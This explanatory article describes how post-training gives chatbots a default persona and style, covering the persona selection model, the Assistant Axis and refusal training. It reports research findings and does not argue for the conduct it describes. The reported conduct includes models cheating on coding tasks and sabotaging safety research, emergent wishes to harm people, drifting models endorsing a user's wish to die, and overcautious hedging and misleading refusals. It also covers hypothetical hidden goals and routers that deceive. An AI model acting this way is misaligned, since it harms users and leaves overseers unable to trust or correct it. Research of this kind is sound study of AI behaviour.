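# How post-training gives language models a default personality and writing style

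## From text predictor to chat assistant

A large language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models, and each writes in a fairly constant voice that is polite, cautious, eager to help and open about being an AI. A persona is a character whose traits, knowledge and voice a model can reproduce in text. A chatbot's default persona, also called the Assistant, is the one it shows when nobody asks for another.

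In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. The result is called a base model, and it will continue a recipe, a forum argument or a legal contract in whatever voice the text already has. Post-training, the name for all later training, turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions. It also gives the model a personality and a recognisable prose style. Developers intended some of this personality and style, but some of it seems to be a side effect of how they collect and reward answers.

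### Predicting text by many authors

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then assigns each possible next token a probability given all the tokens before it, written p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). Training adjusts the network so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. To write, the model draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again. According to Lambert's *Lecture 1*, the overview for his course on post-training, training usually uses 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens from the web, books, code and other documents.

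Whoever wrote the first half of a document usually wrote the second half too, so a model that can infer what sort of person is writing will predict better, even though nothing in this objective refers to authors. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, showed this with a toy encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and a credulous third type believes everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article contains ten propositions by a single unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles and then used it to generate new ones. Of these, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author, and 36% fitted only the credulous type, close to the mix of authors in the training data. A network that ignored authorship would have mixed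 A-type and B-type beliefs in almost every article.

He also used a simple classifier to predict the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article, with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. So the network had learned to represent the author without labels, and that representation influenced what it wrote.

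Real authors are not lists of propositions, and Andreas grants that real models infer authors' states far less cleanly. He cites a less artificial case from 2017, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews and found a single neuron that predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. Forcing the neuron to its highest or lowest value determined whether the reviews the network generated were positive or negative.

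To predict fiction, a model also has to represent the characters. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic give the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a story in which Linda wants a reference from her ex-colleague David, who is secretly after the same job. The model continues the story by having David write a lukewarm letter, which requires some representation of what each of them knows and wants. The paper goes on to propose that post-training selects and refines one such character. On this account, a base model has no opinions or manner of its own but can reproduce those of many other people, and the text so far determines whose it reproduces.

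### One prompt, continued and answered

The best-known demonstration came in January 2022, when OpenAI released InstructGPT, a post-trained version of its base model GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* shows a sample response from each model to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3's output was more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT's response began, "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

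GPT-3's reply is a reasonable prediction, because a line like that on a web page may well belong to a list of exercises. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022): "It's trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage."

Larger base models do the same with more knowledge. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a deadline under an internet gambling law and some facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had post-training, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models could supply the name, but post-training made Tülu treat the words as a question from someone who wants an answer,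 and changed where the reply ends.

### The transcript and the fourteen conversations

A base model can act as a rudimentary assistant before any post-training if its input looks like a conversation with one. The input is usually a transcript with a label before each turn, "Human" or "User" for one speaker and "Assistant" for the other. It ends just after an "Assistant" label, so the most likely continuation is the assistant's reply.

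Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tried this at Anthropic on models of up to 52 billion parameters. They put a 4,600-word prompt of fourteen invented conversations between a person and a helpful AI before the user's request. Two team members had written the prompt ad hoc, before there were any tests to tune it against. The model made little distinction between the two speakers. Unless stopped, it also wrote the human's next line, typically something like "Thanks! This looks great!", so the team used the string "Human:" as the signal to stop.

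The GitHub user jareddk publicly posted the full prompt as *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*. ("HHH" stands for helpful, honest and harmless, the team's aims for an assistant.) Two people made up the prompt, and it already contains much of the manner of later chatbots. It opens by describing an AI that tries to be "helpful, polite, honest, sophisticated, emotionally aware, and humble-but-knowledgeable". Conversations follow on topics such as salting pasta water, flattening a Python dictionary and a tingling hand. When asked about a 1996 election in Bangladesh, the assistant says its memory is hazy, answers anyway and asks the user to double-check.

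The models adopted this manner and extended it. Askell and colleagues report that the models often avoided harmful behaviour, although no sample conversation showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request. This is some evidence that a model infers a whole character from examples of part of it. However, the samples did include a little related behaviour. In one, a user demands to know whether women should stay at home as housewives, and the assistant declines to give a verdict, apologises when the user gets annoyed, and offers the United Nations' position on women's rights.

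A prompt with one conversation worked nearly as well as a prompt with all fourteen. When contractors compared the two versions of the 52-billion-parameter model, they preferred the one-conversation version 47% of the time. The team left out models with no prompt because they would barely have kept to the dialogue format.

A long prompt takes up room in every conversation, so the team also trained its effect into the network, a method they call context distillation. The model being trained, p_θ, minimises

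D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) ),

where p₀ is the original model, C the fixed prompt and X text from a large corpus. The expression measures how far the new model's predictions without the prompt lie from the old model's predictions with it. Ordinary training on the prompt would do something else. With the numbers 1 to 63 as a prompt, a model expects 64 next. After training on those numbers as a text, it expects to meet more lists that start at 1. Distillation keeps the first effect, and it worked nearly as well as the prompt, which contractors preferred only about 53% of the time. An assistant that had existed as a text in front of the model now existed in its parameters.

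Askell and colleagues did not think prompts would be enough. A model that imitates an honest-seeming expert may also imply that it can book a flight, which is true only of the expert. Later systems kept the transcript format and added much more training. The format has also gained roles. OpenAI's (2024) guidelines for its models' behaviour list separate roles for the platform, the application developer, the user, the assistant and software tools. The application sets each message's role, which determines whose instructions take priority in a conflict.

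### The steps of post-training

InstructGPT established the classic order of post-training steps, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes in detail. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to provide the human data.

In the first step, **supervised fine-tuning**, contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to reproduce them by next-token prediction, as in pre-training. This step teaches a model to answer prompts and follow instructions, but it also passes on the tone of the people who wrote the examples and of the rules they followed. Under the rules in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), an open dataset of this kind, contributors should leave no typos in the assistant's replies, offer opinions only on request, and ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. Although none of these rules mentions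 personality, a model that learns from such answers will tend to be tidy, reticent and quick to ask clarifying questions.

**Collecting preferences** determines what the next steps can reward, though it doesn't change the model itself. Contractors at OpenAI ranked several outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts. Anthropic's contractors saw two replies at a time and chose the more helpful and honest one, under instructions to treat the AI "like a friend or an expert". Both methods have people judge an answer's content and manner together. Lambert gives an example with two one-sentence answers about why the sky is blue. The preferred answer explains how air scatters short wavelengths, while the rejected one mentions light and the atmosphere "and stuff". The rejected answer is both vaguer and sloppier in tone, and the judge's choice doesn't show which fault led to the rejection.

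This ambiguity carries over to the **reward model**, which is usually a copy of the language model retrained on the judges' choices. It gives any answer a single score, which is higher for the sort of answer that judges preferred. If judges tend to prefer warmer or longer answers when the facts are equal, those answers will also get higher scores.

In the next stage, **reinforcement learning**, the model writes answers to new prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty limits how far the model moves from its fine-tuned starting point. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate a given text token by token, whereas reinforcement learning uses a score for the whole answer and also makes poor answers less probable. It can therefore change qualities that depend on more than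 any single word, such as length, warmth, the order of points and the amount of hedging, as well as how often the model sticks to the facts it is given.

Contractors preferred the largest version of InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But Ouyang and colleagues also list "long hedging answers to simple questions" among its faults, and Axios called it sometimes overly deferential. They also say that the procedure fits a model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves. Contractors who had produced no training data liked the results about as much, which suggests that these preferences were not peculiar to the original group, but doesn't show that the public shares them.

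**Direct preference optimisation** pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Lambert, who has used it for several open models, estimates that it achieves 80% or more of the final performance at far lower cost. Because it uses the same kind of data, it can change tone in the same ways. However, the answers come from a fixed collection, so the model learns the manner of the people or models that wrote the preferred ones.

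With **AI feedback**, a model replaces some or all of the human judges. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, developers write a list of principles in plain language. Lambert's *Lecture 13* describes how the model uses these principles to criticise and revise its own answers, and also compares answers to produce preference data. One principle concerns whether an answer encourages violence, and another whether it is truthful. A principle can also concern an answer's manner, and one sentence then affects thousands of comparisons. Deliberate training of a model's character grew out of this method.

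Recent recipes add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and the balance has shifted towards post-training. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI put InstructGPT's post-training at under 2% of the compute and data of pre-training, and said it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. Lambert puts the figure for DeepSeek's R1 (2025) at about 5% of the compute. He now thinks the unlocking view holds only for light recipes, and he rejects the idea that post-training is only about style.

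### Persona, writing style and system prompt

People often confuse these terms because they all name things that affect how a chatbot sounds. An invented example shows how they differ. A user asks whether to salt the water for spaghetti, and the chatbot replies, "Yes. Salted water seasons the pasta itself, while sauce only coats it."

If only the writing style changed, the reply might be, "Absolutely, and it makes such a difference! Salted water seasons the pasta *itself*, while sauce only coats it." The advice is the same, and it still comes from an AI with general knowledge of cooking.

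If only the persona changes, the answer might be "Yes. I cooked on ships for thirty years and always salted the water. Sauce only coats the pasta." The sentences are as plain as before, but the speaker now has a past as a ship's cook and would also answer questions about the sea differently.

A system prompt is input text that an application's developer places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Suppose a meal service for heart patients adds the line "All our customers are on low-salt diets." Asked whether to salt a sauce, the Assistant now replies, "No. Leave the salt out and season the sauce with lemon or herbs." It is still the same character, writing as plainly as before, but with different instructions. A developer can also use a system prompt to request a persona, such as a ship's cook, or a style full of exclamation marks, so it is easy to mistake the instructions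 for the Assistant's character.

Training can also give a model a persona with no such instruction. Lambert shows versions of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, after further training towards narrower personalities. Every version refuses to help a user who asks where to buy steroids, but the wording differs. The original's response is "I can't help with that." The sarcastic version's includes a joke about the user becoming the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the poetic version's describes rivers carving stone. Style and persona changed together here, as they usually do outside invented examples, because readers have little besides style to tell them who is speaking.

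## How training picks out one character from many

A base model can already imitate an assistant convincingly, so post-training may only have to make one familiar kind of character much more likely than the others.

### The persona selection model

In February 2026 Marks and colleagues set out this idea as a theory, which they named the persona selection model. They stated the idea more exactly than earlier writers had and surveyed the evidence. They credit the idea itself to Andreas and several other writers, including the pseudonymous janus, whose 2022 essay *Simulators* described language models as simulators of many characters.

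The theory makes four claims. First, pre-training teaches a language model a probability distribution over personas, including rival hypotheses about whether the "Assistant" in a chat transcript is, for example, helpful, rude or manipulative. Second, post-training updates this distribution, with each training example as evidence. If an example shows the Assistant giving answer y to request x, the hypotheses that predicted y gain weight and the others lose it. Third, the result is still a distribution, so chance and the current conversation still affect which version of the Assistant appears. Fourth, the Assistant's traits largely determine how the finished chatbot behaves, so the way to predict its behaviour is to ask what the Assistant would do.

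The theory allows post-training to do more than select an existing character. No character in the pre-training text knew Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, so Claude had to learn it in post-training. Marks and colleagues describe this as the model learning that the Assistant knows the syntax. The theory also allows for a model breaking character. Some chatbots, asked to repeat a word such as "company" many times, eventually produce text that resembles pages from the pre-training corpus, which no helpful person would do. A model can also portray the Assistant poorly. If the model can't count the letters in a word correctly, the Assistant can't either, just as a character in a story can't if the author can't.

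Marks and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how much of a chatbot's behaviour the persona explains and whether the theory will hold as developers make post-training longer and more intensive.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a base model assigns probabilities to three possible speakers behind the replies in a chat transcript: 60% to a knowledgeable friend, 10% to a call-centre agent and 30% to the author of a reference book. All numbers in this example are invented. Post-training then supplies a training example in which the reply is a scripted apology for being unable to help with a request. The friend would reply like this 1% of the time, the agent 40% and the reference author 2%.

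Bayes' rule multiplies each speaker's starting probability by the probability that this speaker would give the reply, then divides by the total. For the agent, this gives

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.60 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.02) = 0.040 / 0.052 ≈ 0.77.

| Speaker | At the start | Probability of the scripted refusal | After one example | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 60% | 0.01 | 11.5% | 0.4% |
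| Call-centre agent | 10% | 0.40 | 77% | 98.9% |
| Reference author | 30% | 0.02 | 11.5% | 0.7% |

The agent was the least likely of the three speakers at first, but one example makes it the most likely, because the other two would hardly ever have written that reply. The agent's other habits become more likely too. Suppose the agent ends half of its replies with an offer of further help, and the other two speakers each do so once in a hundred replies. The chance of such an offer rises from about 6% to about 39% after the one example, even though the example contained no offer. A developer could therefore train a model for one behaviour and also change the rest of its manner.

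The analogy with Bayesian updating is loose. Training adjusts billions of parameters to make the desired reply more probable, without keeping a list of speakers and recalculating the probability of each. People then describe the change as if the network had weighed hypotheses. Post-training can also teach a skill that no character had, whereas Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a candidate that starts at zero.

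One commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues points out that fine-tuning usually gives each new document more weight than a document had in pre-training, so a few examples can change a model more than Bayesian updating would. Another commenter suggests that training settles on whichever character is both common in the corpus and easy to reach from the network's present state. The outcome could then depend on where training started, whereas Bayes' rule gives the same answer whatever the order of the evidence. Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strict claim that fine-tuning is Bayesian conditioning "somewhat too strong" for the evidence.

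### Evidence from narrow training

The best-known evidence comes from a study by Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. In unrelated conversations, the model then expressed desires to harm people or take over the world, which researchers call emergent misalignment. On the persona account, a malicious or sarcastic character is more likely than a competent, ethical assistant to slip security holes into code unasked, so the training raised the probability of such characters. The account also explains why the model does not become broadly misaligned if the user's request in each training example explicitly asks for insecure code. Writing it then shows only that the Assistant follows instructions. Marks and colleagues describe the same pattern at Anthropic, where Claude learned to cheat on coding tasks and went on to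 sabotage safety research, but did not develop these wider faults when the training prompts asked it to cheat. In the worked example, if the user requested a scripted apology, all three speakers would be about equally likely to give one, so their shares would stay at 60%, 10% and 30%.

It is less clear that the theory could have predicted this result. A critic in the discussion of Marks and colleagues argues that the theory would have fit the opposite result just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so a model that stayed well-behaved would also have seemed to make a sensible inference about the code's author. One of the paper's authors replied that the training examples don't resemble ordinary carelessness. He estimated that about a sixth of them add an unrequested command that gives every user full access to a file. He also argued that only the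 change from the original model matters.

Both points can be right. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1% of programmers are malicious and that they write such code ten times as often as the rest. Seeing one example then raises the probability that its programmer is malicious to about 9%, which is nine times higher than before but still low. The author likewise notes that broadly malicious answers are rare in these models, though more common than before. The critic's request for predictions made in advance still stands.

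He also concedes that another result is harder to explain away. Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began answering other questions as if it lived in the nineteenth century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states. It is hard to think of a large group of present-day writers who would do both.

Measurements inside the networks are also consistent with this account. Marks and colleagues describe a study by Wang and colleagues (2025) that used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler components called features. The study found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o that strongly controlled emergent misalignment. The same feature was active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pre-training documents, so the misaligned model was apparently drawing on those characters.

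*Whether, Not Which* (2026) adds that simple classifiers detect emotional content equally well from the internal activity of base models and of their instruction-tuned versions, and presents this as direct support for the theory. The result supports the claim that post-training reuses what pre-training built, but it doesn't show that the reused parts belong to a character, since any theory in which post-training changes little would predict the same result. A more demanding test, raised in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026), is how much of a post-trained model's behaviour researchers can work out from its base model alone.

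### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default persona inside the network and measured where it lies among hundreds of other characters. They studied three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The developers released these between June 2024 and April 2025, and none was a frontier model when the study appeared in January 2026. The team also switched off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning mode. Current commercial chatbots may therefore not have exactly the same internal layout.

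As a network processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find the point for a character, the team drew up 275 roles with the help of Claude Sonnet 4, from editor and gamer to oracle and hive. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Each model answered every question under five different system prompts for each role, which produced 1,200 answers per role.

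GPT-4.1 mini then classified each answer as fully taking on the role, taking it on while still identifying as an AI, or failing to take it on. The team discarded the failures. For each role, they averaged the activations of the remaining answers at a middle layer, keeping full and partial role-play separate, which gave 377 to 463 averages per model. For the default persona, they averaged the activations of answers to the same questions with no system prompt or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

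Principal component analysis, a standard method, then identified the directions along which the roles varied most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation. The main direction was almost the same in all three models, and the roles' positions along it had a correlation above 0.92 between any two models. Fantastical characters such as the bard, ghost and leviathan were towards one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were towards the other.

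The default persona lay almost at the professional end of the main direction, 0.03 from the edge on a scale from 0 to 1 between the outermost roles. On each of the next nine directions, it was at least 0.27 from the nearer edge. Its position is informative because the team calculated the directions from role-play answers and only afterwards placed the default persona among them. However, these answers included partial role-play, in which the model still called itself an AI, and this may account for some of the spread along the main direction.

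For further experiments, the team defined the Assistant Axis directly as

v = (mean activations of the default persona) − (mean activations of all fully played roles).

At the middle layer, this vector points in a similar direction to the main component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71, where 1 means identical directions. But in a sample of ordinary chat responses, all the persona directions together explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. The rest probably reflects the subject and grammar of the answer.

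The roles and traits closest to the default persona show what each model's Assistant resembles. The last column gives Lu and colleagues' results from pushing the models away from that persona.

| Model | Nearest roles | Nearest traits | Identities adopted when pushed away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Generalist, witness, specialist, synthesizer, summarizer | Calm, methodical, structuralist, moderate, conscientious | Mostly nonhuman, rarely human |
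| Qwen 3 32B | Interpreter, generalist, facilitator, collaborator, moderator | Pensive, educational, meticulous, earnest, generous | Human more often than the other models |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Generalist, interpreter, synthesizer, teacher, reviewer | Strategic, patient, diplomatic, generous, supportive | Most likely to change, evenly split between human and nonhuman |

Only the generalist appears on all three lists of roles. The traits suggest that the models differ somewhat in temperament, with Gemma composed and systematic, Qwen thoughtful and teacherly, and Llama more socially skilled. The roles at the opposite extreme were fools, zealots and narcissists for Gemma and Llama, and poets, pirates and leviathans for Qwen. The team repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles. The main direction ran from conscientious, methodical and calm at one end to flippant, mercurial and bitter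 at the other.

#### Pushing models along the axis

To test whether the axis helps produce Assistant-like behaviour or only accompanies it, the team added multiples of the axis to a model's activations while it wrote, a technique called steering. They chose 50 roles near the Assistant end, such as lawyer, researcher and debugger, and asked questions such as "Who are you?" Without steering, a model told to be a lawyer typically explained that it was a language model able to give legal advice.

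With a moderate push away from the Assistant, the models took on the roles more fully. Qwen, playing an economist, said it was born in São Paulo when asked about its origins. As a debugger, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With a stronger push, Llama and Gemma shifted into mystical, poetic prose whatever the role. The three models differ in which identity they fall back on, but the axis affects how firmly each keeps its identity as an AI.

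Steering also helps show when the axis arose. The team took the axis from post-trained models and used it to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the base models two openings to complete, "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", and collected 400 completions of each at every steering strength. Steering towards the Assistant end produced more speakers who were therapists, consultants or other helpful professionals, and fewer with a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and less curious.

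Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant inherits mainly from helpful human characters in the pre-training corpus and later acquires other associations, such as being an AI. This is close to what the persona selection model predicts, and it fits the tidy, agreeable manner of chatbots, since a character assembled from consultants and coaches would tend to sound like them. However, the experiment doesn't show that post-training had to produce this kind of character.

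#### Drift during conversations

Persona drift happens when a model moves away from its default persona during a conversation without being asked to. To measure it, the team had three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play the user in coding help, writing help, therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Each pair of target model and simulated user had 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long.

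In coding and writing, the models stayed within the Assistant's normal range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they moved far towards the other end, whichever model played the user. This typically happened after emotional confessions, demands that the model describe its own experience, or accusations that it was only performing a trained routine. Some creative requests, such as one for a rougher and more ironic voice, had the same effect. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits brought the models back.

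The measurements suggest that the user's latest message matters most to where the model's next answer falls on the axis. The message's content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in that position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous answer. The model can still move a long way over a conversation, because the user's messages build on what it has already written. Anthropic, in its summary of the study for general readers, says that these conversations made models "steadily drift", which may suggest a slow slide rather than a response to each new message.

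In one conversation, Qwen began by hedging about whether it was conscious. The simulated user kept pressing and mentioned that relatives were worried, and Qwen eventually called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama became a distressed user's companion and ended up endorsing a wish to leave the world behind. The team replayed these conversations with a limit on the activations. In each chosen layer, they replaced the activations h with

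h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the axis scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h extends along it and τ is a chosen minimum. Activations above the minimum stay as they are, and lower ones move up to it. With this limit in place, Qwen hedged about consciousness and did not encourage the user's delusion, while Llama recognised signs of serious distress. The limit did not reduce the models' overall performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

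The replays support the idea that moving along the axis helped cause the bad answers, but they cover only a handful of chosen cases. Models also played the users in nearly all the conversations behind these results, although people read every transcript in the main experiment to check that it seemed natural. Lu and colleagues call for a study with human users. They write that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the Assistant's region.

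### Whether the Assistant is one persona among many

Later work casts doubt on the idea that a chatbot asked to play a pirate stops being the Assistant and becomes a pirate, as the picture of the Assistant as one point among hundreds might suggest. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared three conditions in the small model Gemma 3 4B: answering as itself, answering in an assigned role (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot or a dog named Poppy), and writing a story with characters.

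They used sparse autoencoders to find features that distinguish the conditions, then steered with each feature to see its effect. Some features made the Assistant reappear, so that a character started to offer help or acknowledge being an AI. In the middle and late layers, these features were active in role-play and in the default condition, but not in stories. The dog and the janitor therefore seem to be parts that the Assistant plays, while a character in a story is more separate. Only five features in the middle layer and two in the late one were relevant. The team checked its key findings on the larger Llama 3.1 8B, which is still small by current standards.

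*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from self-recognition, a model's ability to pick out text that it wrote itself. Some post-trained models can do this, but base models can't. The proposed explanation is that a post-trained model recognises what the Assistant would have written, and the ability does not carry over to its other personas. These results are compatible with the persona selection model, in which post-training refines the Assistant as well as selecting it, but they count against the simpler view that the Assistant is only the most frequently used of many personas.

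### How much the persona explains

Marks and colleagues describe a range of positions on how much of a chatbot's behavior the Assistant accounts for. If the Assistant accounts for all of it, anyone who fully understood the Assistant's traits and goals would never be surprised by the chatbot. If not, the network might have its own aims, and the Assistant's manner would be a poor guide to them.

At one extreme, the network is a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, wearing the Assistant as a mask. It has its own goals, possibly inhuman ones, and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system running a simulation, and only the simulated Assistant has goals.

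On an intermediate view, the network has a simple mechanism, a "router", that chooses between personas. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to keep users talking. The network could learn to switch persona whenever a user seems bored, and the system as a whole would then pursue engagement although no single persona had that goal. A router could also make the system deceptive without any persona lying. For example, suppose a network can produce two characters, one with knowledge up to 2025 and another whose knowledge ends in 2020. If it were trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could switch to the second character for those questions, and that character would be telling the truth.

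There are two main arguments that the persona explains most behaviour. The first is that post-training may teach little that is new, which would leave little room for new goals to form. The evidence on this is mixed. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that models struggle to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, while Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models appear to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. The second is that a base model can already imitate people who pursue goals, and it is easier for training to adapt this ability than to build a separate one, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands.

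Neither argument rules out other goals. Neural networks have learned to play chess and Go at superhuman level by reinforcement learning without human examples, and so without personas to draw on. As developers extend reinforcement learning, chatbots could rely less on imitated characters. Marks and colleagues had not noticed the theory becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is an impression, not a measurement. In the discussion of their post, a reader who draws on the scenario *AI 2027* expects heavy training to gradually distort the Assistant itself until it no longer resembles any character from the pre-training corpus. The Assistant would then be neither a mask nor a simulation, and the distinction between it and the network would break down.

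#### Results that are awkward for the theory

Some evidence suggests that post-trained models don't contain a hidden agent with constant aims. Outside the chat format, these models mostly behave like base models. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats with no markers of a conversation, it treated the request as part of a programmer's notebook file and wrote the rest of the file. A hidden agent would presumably have left some trace of its aims in that text.

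The Assistant's preferences can affect how a model predicts the user's words. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that asked for a dice probability if a coin landed heads, or code for poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, where a neutral predictor should treat the coin as fair. Claude continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The bias towards the task Claude prefers appeared across many variants, whereas its base model usually gave each side about 50%.

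Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the test on open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. He paired ten harmless tasks with ten harmful ones. Across 400 prompts, he varied the order of the tasks and the side of the coin assigned to each, so that a general bias toward the word "heads" could not create the effect. The base models were close to neutral. After post-training, Qwen 2.5 14B assigned the harmless outcome a probability of about 83%, but Llama 3.1 8B assigned it only about 54%. The effect generally grew with model size within a family, although the small Gemma 3 4B leaned slightly the other way, which nobody has explained.

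Nguyen could also trace when the bias appears, because OLMo's developers publish the model after each training stage. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, the bias was absent after supervised fine-tuning and rose sharply during preference training, which used pairs of chat responses. A sister model went through the same stages, but its preference data compared good and bad reasoning, and it never acquired the bias. This suggests that judgements about an assistant's conduct caused the bias, at least in this model family.

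The bias might instead come from what post-training taught the models about users. Nguyen thinks this unlikely, since safety training contains many harmful requests and should make a model expect more of them. Narrow training on bad advice also reduced the bias, and reversed it in Llama 3.1 8B in two of three cases, although the users in that training data made only ordinary requests. The bias seems to change with the Assistant's character. It is unclear whether that character affects how the model predicts other speakers, or whether post-training has given the model as a whole preferences.

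The coin-toss result is compatible with both views. The network may have adopted the Assistant's preferences as its own, as the shoggoth view holds, or the Assistant's traits may leak into other characters that the operating system runs. But the result does rule out the strictest version of the operating-system view, in which a post-trained model still only predicts text. Another test also rules out that version. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a document that began with instructions for making anthrax, it changed the subject every time, even though there was no conversation and no Assistant.

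Researchers have also found features that exist only in post-trained models. In one study these made up less than 1% of all features, but many concerned typical chatbot behaviour, such as refusals and answers to questions about the model's emotions. Marks and colleagues don't know whether these features extend the Assistant or were learned from scratch. The search may also be biased, since features carried over from pre-training may be easier for people to interpret and so easier to find.

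Self-contradiction is harder to explain as the behaviour of a character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its private reasoning, told the user it was incorrect, then said it was correct and apologised. People rarely do this over a simple sum. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an actor with contradictory stage directions, who has to play someone both knowledgeable and inclined to answer "no" to what looks like a trick question. This explanation is plausible, but the theory is difficult to refute because it can count human-like behaviour as a good performance and strange behaviour as a poor one.

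*Are we aligning the model or just its mask*, an essay without experiments of its own, argues that preference training and written constitutions could do much to align a model if the persona is all there is, but might leave the underlying system unaffected if a shoggoth is behind it. The essay also points out that, in either case, raters typically score each answer for helpfulness, harmlessness and accuracy, and nobody asks them which answer a wise and honest character would give. If the persona selection model is right, their scores still select a character, but one that nobody has described in advance.

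## What refusal training adds to the character

Much of the Assistant's manner comes from raters' tastes, but developers write down what it should refuse. They train it to refuse so that it won't help with weapons, fraud or abuse. Each refusal also has a tone, and on the persona account that tone is evidence about the speaker, like the scripted apology in the call-centre example.

### One request, four cautious replies

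Suppose a user asks how to open a filing cabinet after losing the key. Nearly everyone who asks this is honest, though a snooping colleague could ask it too. A cautious chatbot might reply in any of four ways.

| Reply | Example | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with opening locks." | Withholds it |
| Hedge | "Drilling out the lock might work, though it depends on the cabinet and may not suit every case." | Weakens it |
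| Disclaimer | "As an AI language model, I am not a locksmith. Drill out the lock and fit a new one." | Leaves it whole but adds a warning about the speaker |
| Redirected answer | "I won't explain how to break the lock, but the maker can usually cut a new key from the number stamped on the front." | Replaces it with safer help |

The "can't" in the refusal is misleading, since the model could describe how to open a filing cabinet. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by von Recum and colleagues that divides the refusals in training data into "cannot", for a lack of ability, and "should not", for a policy. The stock apology uses the wording of the first kind for a refusal of the second kind.

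### How developers train refusals

The simplest way to teach refusal is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example refusals, including any apology they share. In preference training, judges choose a refusal over a harmful answer, which rewards both the decision and its wording. If they also choose good answers over needless refusals, the model learns when not to refuse. Reinforcement learning can add a separate safety score. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, for example, are based on separate clauses of a written policy, which makes the feedback more detailed.

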